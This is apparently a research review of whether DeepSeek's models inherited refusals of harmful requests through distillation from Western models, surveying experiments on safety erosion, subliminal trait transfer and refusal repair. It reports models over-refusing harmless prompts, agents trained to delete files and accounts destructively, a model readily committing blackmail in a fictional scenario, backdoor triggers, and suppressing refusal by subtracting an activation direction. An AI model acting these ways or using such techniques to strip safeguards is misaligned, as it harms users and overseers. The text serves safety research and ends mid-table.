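Researchers can rephrase harmful requests to test whether a student has learned more than a surface pattern. Bianchi and colleagues trained some students to refuse harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, and others to refuse harmful instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking into one. The students trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than those trained on instructions. Jailbreaks are a more demanding form of rephrasing. In the experiment by Zhang, Loye and colleagues, training on R1's ordinary replies cut unsafe answers by 40 points on plain requests but by only 12 on the stronger jailbreak.

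Testing a model in other languages can help show whether it responds to the meaning of a request or only to its wording. Zhang, Liu and colleagues used a test that included Swahili and Javanese, which were absent from the training data. After training, Qwen3 8B gave fewer incoherent answers in these languages but more unsafe ones. Llama 3 8B became slightly safer in both, so there was no consistent pattern.

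Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones test whether a student refuses too readily. A student that reacts to the word "kill", for example, may refuse to explain how to kill weeds. The student that Bianchi and colleagues trained on 2,000 safety examples showed exaggerated caution on more than half of 50 such prompts.

These tests can show that a model's refusals are shallow, but not where they came from. Safety training often produces shallow refusals even when a developer writes its own examples. R1 gives unsafe answers much more often under jailbreaks, but this is about as likely if it learned its refusals from DeepSeek's own data as if it copied them from another model, so the increase is little evidence for either explanation.

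### Correcting the student's own answers

On-policy distillation should produce deeper refusals, because the teacher can correct a student that has begun to comply. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods. The teacher was SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had made its pre-training data safer by rewriting harmful web pages and adding refusals. The student, SmolLM2, was the same size and had ordinary pre-training. After distillation, the researchers fine-tuned each student on school mathematics problems to see whether its safety would last.

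| How SmolLM2 learned to refuse | Unsafe answers before mathematics | Unsafe answers after mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training, no teacher | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Off-policy, with SafeLM as teacher | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| On-policy, with an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| On-policy, with SafeLM as teacher | 0.2% | 5.2% |

Every student also trained on a standard set of safety examples, so the figures from before the mathematics training are weak evidence about the teachers. After that training, a student distilled off-policy from SafeLM was no better protected than one given ordinary safety training, while a student distilled on-policy from the same teacher kept most of its safety.

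In one example, the student's refusal became more complete during training. The researchers asked it for the best tools for scraping email addresses. After 250 steps of on-policy training, the student began with "I'm sorry" but then described some tools. After 500 steps, it refused without naming any.

The method worked less well across model families. After the mathematics training, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers 11.9% of the time when SafeLM had taught it, compared with 16.7% when it had received ordinary safety training. Shang and colleagues used only one safety-pretrained teacher. Its advantage disappeared when they deliberately added large amounts of harmful material to the later fine-tuning.

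If DeepSeek copied refusals from ChatGPT or Claude, it almost certainly used off-policy distillation, the weaker method. Even the off-policy students in this experiment had an advantage over DeepSeek, because they saw SafeLM's token probabilities. Refusals copied from text alone could wear off during later training on mathematics and code. The on-policy distillation in V4 might preserve refusals better, but its teachers were DeepSeek's own specialists. The third row of the table also suggests that on-policy distillation achieves little with an ordinary teacher.

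A developer that has its own model's weights may not need an outside teacher. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) turned the student into its own teacher by adding an internal signal associated with refusal. The student then answered 100 harmful prompts, and the training adjusted its probabilities for 50 tokens linked to refusing. Averaged over seven safety tests, unsafe answers from Qwen2.5 7B fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, while Llama 3 8B barely changed, from 3.8% to 3.5%. Both models already refused most harmful requests, so the experiment shows that strengthening a refusal habit can take little training, but it doesn't show how to create one. The result still weakens the argument that DeepSeek would have needed a Western model to make its own model refuse.

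### Refusals that never appear in the text

A teacher's outputs may contain no refusals because nobody asked it anything harmful. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) studied an artificial version of this in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse prompts containing a secret trigger, a particular combination of common words, and to behave normally otherwise. The teachers refused 99% to 100% of triggered prompts. The students learned only from prompts without the full trigger, either by copying the teacher's text or by matching its token probabilities.

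Students that copied the teacher's answers to everyday requests refused an average of 1.1% of triggered prompts, about the same as before training. Students that matched the teacher's probabilities on the same requests averaged 57.5%, with a range of 19% to 85.5%. So the probabilities contained information about a rule that the teacher never applied in the training data, and nearly all of that information was lost in the sampled text. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) also reports a teacher whose triggered behaviour did not transfer, although the researchers had trained that behaviour only weakly.

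A secret trigger is a much narrower condition than harmfulness, so real refusals might affect a teacher's ordinary text more. The result still suggests that a student trained on Claude's solutions to harmless coding problems would not have learned Claude's rule for refusing weapons requests.

### If 1% of the examples were refusals

DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples. If 1% of a set that size were copied refusals, the number would be

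$$800{,}000 \times 0.01 = 8{,}000$$

That is 8 to 16 times the 500 to 1,000 examples that Bianchi and colleagues found sufficient. But it is a smaller share of the training data, 1% compared with their 2.4% to 4.8%. In a set as small as theirs, 1% would be about 200 examples. They saw harmfulness begin to fall at 100, so 1% would probably have some effect whether the number or the share of examples matters more. Their experiment cannot show which does, because they never varied the amount of ordinary data.

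A distiller might delete the refusals first, but the filter would have to be very thorough to bring 8,000 below the level that mattered in that experiment:

| Refusals the filter removes | Refusals left | Compared with 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 16 times as many |
| 90% | 800 | 1.6 times as many |
| 99% | 80 | About a sixth |
| All | 0 | None |

The simplest filter searches for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I can't help". It would catch the simple refusals but miss many of the longer, more careful replies. If the 8,000 had the same mix as o1-mini's replies in the study by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, about 4,600 would be simple refusals and 2,600 boundary examples. The filter would remove the simple refusals, which made two of the study's students safer, and keep many of the boundary examples, which the researchers blamed for the damage. Such a filter might therefore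 leave a student less safe than no filter.

Jahan and Sun (2025) came close to testing complete removal in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*. They trained Llama 3 8B on 25,000 harmless medical answers from a specialist model, Meditron-7B. The student gave unsafe answers to 86% of harmful prompts, compared with 46% before training and 66% for the teacher. Shang and colleagues cite this study as a case in which an aligned teacher produced a less safe student, but Meditron was not very safe itself, and the training data contained none of its refusals. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks can also weaken a student's existing refusals.

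If DeepSeek removed every refusal from the text it allegedly collected, that text is an unlikely source of its models' harm refusals.

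## Experiments that train a student on ordinary tasks

According to its accusers, DeepSeek mainly collected answers about reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. If that text contained no harmful requests, it gave DeepSeek's models no refusals to copy, but it could still have changed how they respond to such requests. Researchers have found that training on harmless tasks can erode refusals a student already has, whoever wrote the training text. They have also found that it can move the student towards its teacher's attitude to harm, even when the text never mentions harm. If the teacher is cautious, the second effect counteracts the first.

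### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data could weaken its refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this depends on the data. They trained each of seven chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,600 examples from one of five harmless datasets, with three runs per dataset. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They counted refusal as weakened if the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

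| Training data | Runs that weakened refusal | Median rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca (coding instructions) | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3 of 21 | A few points at most, except in one model |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 of 21 | A few points at most |

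Llama 3.1 8B gave a numbered plan when asked for help with robbing a bank after training on Alpaca, but still refused after the same amount of training on GSM8K. *RefusalGuard* (2026), however, reports a substantial loss of safety when the same model was trained on the same mathematics problems. Perhaps one group trained harder or longer. Cao and colleagues also trained all the parameters of two models on the general and coding instructions. The models complied with 0.7% and 3.1% of harmful requests before this training, and with 41% to 84% afterwards.

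About three quarters of R1's fine-tuning set was mathematics and code, and most of the rest was general material. Judging by these results, the mathematics may have done little damage to any refusals the model had, while the coding and general material was more likely to weaken them.

Distillation on harmless tasks has the same effect. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* describes an experiment with three small chat models, each taught by a larger model from its own family. The students learned from reference answers to harmless instructions and from their teachers' token probabilities. The researchers varied the prompt template, the format around each message. A chat template adds special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and a plain template leaves them out. The table gives the share of unsafe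 answers on HarmBench.

| Student | Before distillation | After, plain template | After, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

On another test, SORRY-Bench, Gemma's rate rose from 16% to 51% with the chat template but only to 19% with the plain one. All three teachers had safety training, but it did not protect the students. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers, which involves no teacher, raised Qwen's HarmBench rate to 31.9% with the chat template, slightly more than distillation did.

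Companies normally train chatbots in the chat format, which was the more harmful condition in this experiment. But the experiment included no mathematics, code or reasoning data, so it is only a rough guide to what DeepSeek allegedly collected.

### The refusal direction

The usual explanation for erosion involves a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes for each token at each layer. Researchers average the activations for harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and take the difference:

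$$r = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

Here *h* stands for the activations, the bar for an average, and *r* is called the refusal direction. Subtracting a multiple of *r* from the activations while the model is writing makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse more. König and colleagues used subtraction to suppress refusal in their teachers.

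New training can rotate this direction. After distillation with the chat template, its cosine similarity to the original (1 if two directions are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular) was 0.53 in Gemma, 0.54 in Qwen and 0.75 in Llama. With the plain template, the similarity stayed at 0.97 or above. In Gemma, distillation with the chat template also reduced the distance between harmful and harmless prompts, measured along the direction, from 369 to 176.

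A student with weakened refusals might no longer detect harmful requests, or it might detect them and answer anyway. To test this, Cao and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. They fitted probes to each original model, froze them, and applied them to 138 fine-tuned versions, including the fully trained ones. At the last token of the request, the probes distinguished harmful from harmless requests as well in every version as in the original models, even in a version that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins, the probes missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals.

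The separation that Cao and colleagues report is the distance between the average probe scores for the two kinds of request, divided by the spread of the scores. At that last template token, the distance fell to 0.53 of its original size and the spread grew by a factor of 1.30. That gives

$$\frac{0.53}{1.30} \approx 0.41$$

which is close to the median of 0.38 that they measured directly. Where refusal survived, the median was 0.87.

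So these models still detect that a request is harmful but are less likely to refuse it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) makes a similar argument and adds that this explains why safety training is easy to restore as well as easy to break. If that is right, a developer who noticed the damage could repair it with a modest amount of safety training.

Erosion also requires a model that already refuses some requests. DeepSeek fine-tuned both V3 and R1 from V3-Base, which had no safety training, and any refusals in the fine-tuning data were mixed in with the harmless answers. Bianchi and colleagues found that adding a few hundred refusals to 20,000 ordinary examples was enough to make a model much safer. Erosion is therefore a better explanation for a release that DeepSeek made by training an already cautious model further on ordinary tasks than it is for V3 or R1.

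### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The best-known experiments on hidden transfer come from Cloud and colleagues (2025). They gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal, such as owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained on those lists began to name the same animal as its favourite. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between models that had started from different random weights, and that their theory relies on both models starting from the same weights.

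A simplified version of the theory shows why. Let δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its preference, and let *J* be the matrix that translates small parameter changes into changes in the model's output on the training prompts. If the student starts from the same parameters as the teacher had before that change, their outputs differ by about *J*δ. One small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's parameters by η*J*ᵀ*J*δ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

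$$\delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^{2} \ge 0$$

The overlap cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and it moves the student towards that change whenever the change affects the training outputs. This holds whatever the prompts are about. But if the student starts from different parameters than the teacher, it has a different *J*, and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to owls, so the inequality no longer follows.

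Tang and colleagues tested how much the shared start matters in practice, using small models that had not been trained as assistants. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
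| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The teacher and student evidently don't have to share a base model, but when they didn't, the effect was usually small. Most of the exceptions were in on-policy distillation, where the student had access to the teacher's token probabilities. In those experiments, a teacher built from a different base model sometimes passed on more of its preference than one built from the student's own. DeepSeek could not have used this method with only text from Claude or ChatGPT.

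Hidden transfer also depends on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on about 26,000 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, built on the same model. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time when trained with the smallest LoRA adapter, but only 3% of the time when all its parameters were trained. With 500,000 lists, full training also transferred the preference strongly. R1's fine-tuning set was larger than that, so full training would not by itself rule out hidden transfer. The different starting weights are a stronger reason to doubt it, since Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between different base models.

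*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests a reason. It treats a trait as a direction in the model's activations, much like the refusal direction. In its tests, a direction taken from one OLMo 3 model also helped explain number lists written by another model in that family, but directions did not carry over between families.

### How much unsafe behaviour reaches the student

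A favourite animal is a much simpler trait than a willingness to do harm. König and colleagues tested refusal itself, suppressing it to different degrees in a teacher built on the same model as its student. These are the unsafe answers to 100 harmful prompts:

| Refusal direction subtracted | Llama 2 teacher | Llama 2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
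| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

They define the transfer ratio as the student's extra unsafe answers divided by the teacher's. For the last Qwen row it is

$$\tau = \frac{60 - 6}{92 - 4} \approx 0.61$$

and for the last Llama row it is 0.32. A Llama teacher that gave unsafe answers to 45 of the 100 prompts had almost no effect on its student, so the damage to the teacher had to be severe before much of it transferred.

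The first row is closer to DeepSeek's situation, because Claude and ChatGPT do refuse harmful requests. Students of the unaltered teachers lost almost none of their caution. This seems to conflict with the evidence on erosion, but these students learned from text written by their own model. Training on another company's text changes a model more, so it probably puts more of the model's existing behaviour at risk.

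*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* extends the question to agents, models that act through software tools. The researchers trained a Llama model to delete files and accounts even when milder options were available. This model then wrote plans for safe tasks, and the researchers discarded every plan that mentioned deletion. They trained a student, built on the same Llama model, on the remaining plans. On ambiguous tasks, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model.

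Part of that rise had nothing to do with deletion. A student whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks still reached 16.4%, because the teacher's short plans taught the student to commit to one action immediately. When the researchers let the agents look up information before acting, the destructive teacher's student acted destructively first in 24.9% of episodes, 20.0 percentage points more than a student whose teacher had learned reversible actions in the same format.

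When the student was a Qwen model instead, its rate on the simpler test rose 9.3 points, from 16.2% to an average of 25.5%. That average is unreliable because the three training runs ended at 35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%. The researchers also did not run a harmless-teacher control for this pair, and in Llama that control produced a rise of 15.2 points. The result is therefore weak evidence that the destructive habit passed from one model family to another.

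### Imprinting across model families

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) is the study closest to DeepSeek's alleged case. It tested whether correct answers to ordinary questions can carry a teacher's attitude to harm into a student with a different base model. Tang and Yen made two teachers from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, one that tended to accept harm to people for the sake of a goal and one that tended to avoid it. They did the same with a model from Mistral. The teachers then answered science and reasoning questions step by step. Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers, and the data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

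They tested the students on ManagerBench, in which a model running a business operation must choose between meeting its goal and avoiding a stated risk of injury to people. The two Qwen3 teachers differed by 31.4 points in how often they avoided harm, and the two Mistral teachers by 26.8. The next table shows the difference between their students, and its share of the teachers' difference.

| Student | Taught by Qwen3 pair | Taught by Mistral pair |
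|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.7 points (88%) | 13.6 points (51%) |
| Ministral 8B (from Mistral) | 15.2 points (48%) | 6.0 points (22%) |
| Granite 4.1 8B (from IBM) | 23.5 points (75%) | 0.3 points (1%) |

In four of the six pairings, the teacher and student came from different companies. The share in those four ranged from 1% to 75% and averaged 44%, so a student can pick up this kind of leaning without sharing its teacher's starting weights. Worked answers in ordinary language evidently pass on more of the leaning than lists of numbers do.

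Some of the signal was in small differences in wording. The two teachers would have chosen different next words at about 2% of the positions in a response, and these were usually ordinary words unrelated to safety. When Tang and Yen excluded those positions from training, the difference between the students shrank by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen2.5. Having another model paraphrase all the answers did not remove the difference. A DeepSeek engineer who searched the collected text for refusals or safety language would not have found this signal.

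Imprinting is different from inheriting refusals. Tang and Yen found no consistent difference on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench between the students of harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers. But the teachers themselves hardly differed on those tests, so the students had little difference to inherit. The unmodified Qwen3 and Mistral teachers make a more useful comparison, because Qwen3 complied with 29% of harmful requests on SORRY-Bench and Mistral with 54%. If students inherited refusal from ordinary answers, Qwen3's students should have ended up more cautious than Mistral's.

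| Student | Complied before training | After Qwen3's answers | After Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.1% | 48.9% | 44.1% |
| Ministral 8B | 68.0% | 57.7% | 67.5% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 32.7% | 24.6% | 25.0% |

Only Ministral fits that prediction. Granite improved by about the same amount with either teacher, and Qwen2.5 became less safe with both, with a slightly larger decline under the more cautious one. The student's own earlier training seems to have mattered more than which teacher it had. The Granite and Ministral results also show that distillation on harmless tasks does not always erode refusals.

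In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Arthur Conmy reports further transfers between model families, using a teacher's answers to 20,000 general prompts. He trained a base Llama model with 3 billion parameters on answers from a Qwen model that often repeats Chinese state claims. The student then denied about 35% of the documented facts in a test on sensitive Chinese subjects, compared with about 1% before training. Removing the few answers that touched on China did not prevent this. Training on answers from a Gemma model that readily committed blackmail in a fictional office scenario raised one student's blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%, but the behaviour did not transfer to a base Qwen model. Conmy has not established the cause, and he notes that general political content may explain part of the Chinese result.

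He also found that adding just 660 prompts about China, with answers from an honest model, reduced the denials to roughly 5%. DeepSeek says it used thousands of safety prompts to train R1, so its own data could probably have overridden a leaning absorbed from Claude or ChatGPT on the subjects those prompts covered.

General safety training may leave more of the leaning in place. Tang and Yen trained some of their students further on pairs of better and worse replies to safety prompts. The difference in harm avoidance between Qwen2.5 students of the unmodified Qwen3 teacher and those of the harm-accepting one fell from 14.6 points to 12.8. For Granite, it fell from 16.6 points to 7.0.

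### Copying a teacher's mistakes

A student may also copy its teacher's errors more faithfully than its correct answers. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) trained over 4,000 image, audio and very small text models and compared distilled students with similar models that had not learned from the teacher. Where distillation made a student clearly more like its teacher, the added agreement was mainly on inputs the teacher got wrong.

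This is partly to be expected. Two well-trained models already agree where both are correct, so the remaining room for agreement is mostly in their mistakes. Mason-Williams and colleagues used the teacher's full probabilities and did not test chatbots or refusals, but their result still suggests a risk for a developer in DeepSeek's position. If Claude gave an unsafe answer to a request that looked like ordinary coding, a filter for refusals would miss it, and the student would learn from it like any other answer.

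### What to expect from a Claude or GPT teacher

DeepSeek pre-trained V3-Base itself, so V3 and R1 do not share starting weights with Claude or any GPT model. Several other conditions from these experiments also differ in DeepSeek's case:

| Condition | Effect in the experiments | Claude or GPT teaching DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting weights | Strongest hidden transfer | Absent |
| Access to the teacher's token probabilities | Transfer between different models more often | Almost certainly absent |
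| Worked answers in ordinary language | Imprinting between some families | Present, if the accusations are right |
| Student already refuses | Refusals often erode | Absent for V3-Base, possible for later releases |
| Later safety training | Can restore refusals and weaken imprinting | Present for R1, by DeepSeek's account |

Training on harmless Claude or GPT answers would most likely leave a model's refusals of harmful requests unchanged or reduce them. Cao and colleagues found that training on coding and general instructions typically reduced refusals by 15 to 22 points, but their training data included no safety examples. DeepSeek's own safety data would have offset some or all of such a loss. These experiments give no good reason to expect that training on Claude's solutions to programming problems would teach a DeepSeek model to refuse weapons requests.

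For broader judgements about harm, a small shift towards the teacher is plausible. Suppose Claude avoids harm 20 points more often than whatever else DeepSeek might have used as a teacher. At the 44% average from Tang and Yen's four cross-company pairings, the resulting students would differ by

$$20 \times 0.44 \approx 9 \text{ points}$$

However, their students learned only from the teacher's answers. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic reported in February equal about 19% of a fine-tuning set the size of R1's. If the effect shrinks in proportion, it falls to less than 2 points, which would be hard to detect with an ordinary safety test. The 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic reported for July 2026 could have had a larger effect, and V4.1-Flash is the first model to check for it.

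Training on harmless text can erode a model's safety behaviour no matter who wrote the text, so this erosion cannot show that the model had a Western teacher. R1 gave unsafe answers more often than V3 in DeepSeek's own tests. Training on Claude's reasoning could have contributed to that, but so could the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples that DeepSeek says it generated with its own model.

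## Before-and-after tests of the models DeepSeek distilled from R1

Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs. DeepSeek disclosed the training method, and nobody disputes that R1 was the teacher. Anyone can download the six models and the models they started from, so researchers can measure how refusals changed during distillation.

DeepSeek fine-tuned each of six open models from Alibaba and Meta on the same set of about 800,000 examples it had made for R1, going through the set two or three times. It added no reinforcement learning, because it wanted to show what distillation could achieve alone. The table lists the starting model for each distilled model, as given in *DeepSeek-R1*, and how often the distilled model replied safely to the 310 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a public test. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) ran the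 test on all six and graded the replies with Llama Guard, a safety classifier.

| Student | Starting model | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 46.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 42.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 50.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 55.3% |

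Five of the six students began as base models, without the full safety training that developers give chatbots. The 70B student began as an "Instruct" model, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Only tests on the 70B student, therefore, can show what distillation did to refusals that a developer had deliberately trained.

### Llama 3.3 before and after distillation

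*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the 70B student with the Llama model it came from, mostly using GPT-4o as the judge. Higher figures in the table are better.

| Test | Prompts | Llama 3.3 Instruct | R1 student |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench (requests that break laws or company policies): safe replies | 5,694 | 52.9% | 46.0% |
| Help with cyberattacks: safe replies | 377 | 27.1% | 22.3% |
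| Running malicious code: safe replies | 500 | 70.4% | 43.2% |
| Phishing conversations: no attack attempted | 200 | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks resisted | 810 | 17.9% | 25.4% |
| Prompt injections resisted | 251 | 74.9% | 61.0% |
| Harmless requests answered in full | 250 | 96.8% | 94.8% |

(A prompt injection is an instruction planted in the model's input to override the one it should follow.)

The distilled model was clearly less safe than Llama on AIR-Bench and with malicious code. The drop in safety on cyberattacks amounts to 18 prompts and could be chance, and Llama hardly ever refused phishing requests even before distillation. Zhou and colleagues conclude that distillation reduced safety in every test, but their jailbreak result contradicts this. They found that R1 models sometimes noticed the danger in a jailbreak while reasoning.

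Distillation also changed which requests the model refused. On AIR-Bench, Llama was more than 20 points safer on security risks, while the distilled model was 11 points safer on hate and toxicity. When both models gave unsafe answers, the distilled model's were usually more detailed, which made them more useful to someone with bad intentions.

Jiang and colleagues compared the same two models on 350 pairs of replies, including replies that Llama Guard had flagged. GPT-4o judged Llama's reply safer in 45.7% of pairs and the distilled model's safer in 32.3%. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports a much larger change under an attack that adds a suffix to the prompt, which succeeded 7.9% of the time against the starting model and 58.6% against the distilled one. However, it lists the starting model as Llama 3.1 instead of 3.3, so some of the increase may reflect differences between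 the two Llama versions.

### Tests in Chinese

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), from the telecoms company China Unicom, tested all six distilled models on a Chinese safety benchmark. On average, the distilled models refused 59.4% of risky questions, compared with 60.7% for the models the researchers used as the "before" versions. The researchers conclude that distillation harmed safety.

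That average is hard to interpret because the researchers used the Instruct version of every starting model as the "before" model. DeepSeek's own list and the one in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) both show that five of the six distilled models did not start from an Instruct version. For those five, the study compares DeepSeek's fine-tuning with Alibaba's or Meta's and does not measure what distillation removed.

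The 70B pair is a valid comparison. Refusals rose from 52.5% to 55.1%, while harmful replies fell from 6.9% to 3.5%. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 463 questions, so the rise in refusals is only 12 questions. The distilled model refused 12 fewer questions about discrimination and 24 more about what the benchmark calls violations of values. Zhang, Lei and colleagues suggest that Llama had seen little Chinese text and that DeepSeek's data filled the gap. Some of the new refusals could be political, since the benchmark's categories include inciting separatism.

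### Why the students refuse less

The loss of refusals in the English tests has three possible causes. R1 may refuse less than Llama did, DeepSeek's data may have contained too few refusals, or long reasoning may weaken the distilled model's remaining tendency to refuse.

R1's own behaviour explains only part of the loss. R1 gave safe replies to 51.6% of the AIR-Bench prompts, almost as many as Llama, so a perfect copy of R1 would have lost about 1 point instead of 7. With malicious code, R1 was safe 49.6% of the time, and copying it could account for 21 of the 27 points lost. On StrongREJECT, R1 scored 84.7%, far above all six of its students. (Jiang and colleagues took R1's sampling settings from DeepSeek's API. If they also ran the model there, DeepSeek's filter may have raised its score.)

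A shortage of refusals in the data is plausible. DeepSeek's categories for the examples include none for safety, so any refusals were presumably among the general ones. These made up 22% of the set but were much shorter than the others. Using DeepSeek's average lengths, their share of the text was

$$\frac{177{,}812 \times 1{,}420}{804{,}745 \times 5{,}355} \approx 0.06$$

or about 6%, and refusals could be only a fraction of that. R1 could have supplied more. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, found that it often noticed a risk in its reasoning and then complied anyway, but that it would write refusals when told to refuse clearly harmful requests.

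When Jiang and colleagues made the students skip their chain of thought by inserting an empty one, the 70B student's safe replies rose from 55.3% to 99.7%, and the 1.5B student's rose from 19.2% to 95.2%. Part of this gain is automatic, because the researchers had graded the reasoning together with the answer, and an empty chain of thought cannot contain anything harmful. But when R1 and its students reasoned normally, 36.5% of their final answers were unsafe, so most of the gain probably comes from safer answers.

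The distilled models could therefore still refuse, but their reasoning led them away from doing so. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes how this can happen. In its probes of poorly aligned reasoning models, the internal signal for refusal stayed strong through most of the chain of thought, then dropped sharply at the end. Cutting the reasoning short reduced the drop and produced more refusals. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that models trained on harmless reasoning problems can reason their way into complying with harmful requests, partly by treating them as less harmful than they are.

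Long reasoning alone does not explain the unsafe replies, however. When Jiang and colleagues made the 70B student reason for longer than it normally would, its share of safe replies also rose, to 86.9%. The extra steps may have given it a chance to reconsider. The most likely explanation for the unsafe replies is that DeepSeek's data trained the students to reason at length towards a useful answer but included few examples in which that reasoning ended in a refusal.

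### Restoring refusals

If the students mainly lacked examples of refusals, adding some should help. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues gave R1 harmful prompts with an instruction to refuse when it found a clear risk, and kept 15,000 replies in which it refused, about 2% of the size of DeepSeek's training set. They trained five of the students once on these replies, then tested them on XSTest, which contains 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous.

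The last column applies the equation from Du and colleagues, in which *K* measures how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from ordinary ones. It counts a partial refusal as an answer.

| Student | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after | *K*, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.5% → 85.5% | 18.0% → 72.0% | 0.9 → 0.8 |
| 7B | 35.5% → 98.0% | 8.4% → 88.8% | 1.8 → 1.8 |
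| 8B | 24.5% → 87.0% | 6.8% → 35.6% | 1.5 → 2.5 |
| 14B | 24.5% → 87.0% | 4.8% → 23.6% | 1.9 → 3.1 |
| 32B | 26.5% → 81.0% | 4.8% → 18.8% | 2.0 → 2.9 |

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues call the increase in refusals of harmless requests slight, but one model refuses 89% of them. The two smallest students became much more inclined to refuse but no better at choosing what to refuse, while the larger three did get better at it. Every prompt in the added data was harmful, so the data included no harmless requests that sounded similar. The students' average score on mathematics, science, coding and truthfulness tests barely changed.

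Smaller sets can work too. *STAR-1* (2025) used 1,000 selected examples and reports a loss of only 1.1% to 3.0% in reasoning. The selection mattered: one model averaged 90.3 on four safety tests after training on the 1,000 highest-rated examples, and 76.0 after training on 1,000 of medium quality. China Unicom's researchers used about 50,000 examples, a mixture of safety instructions and reasoning problems, on the six students and on R1 itself. Average refusals rose from 60.5% to 68.9%. (Their text gives the gain as 18.39 points, but their table shows 8.39.)

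### GPT-3.5 as the teacher

Jiang and colleagues ran the repair experiment closest to the accusations against DeepSeek. They collected two sets of safe replies to 40,000 instructions, a little under half of which were harmful. The 70B student wrote one set, with its reasoning, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the other, without reasoning. The researchers then trained two of the smaller students on each set. WildJailbreak tests models with jailbreaks, and LiveCodeBench measures programming ability.

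| Student | Added replies | Safe on StrongREJECT | Safe on WildJailbreak | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 36.4% | 49.6% | 39.3% |
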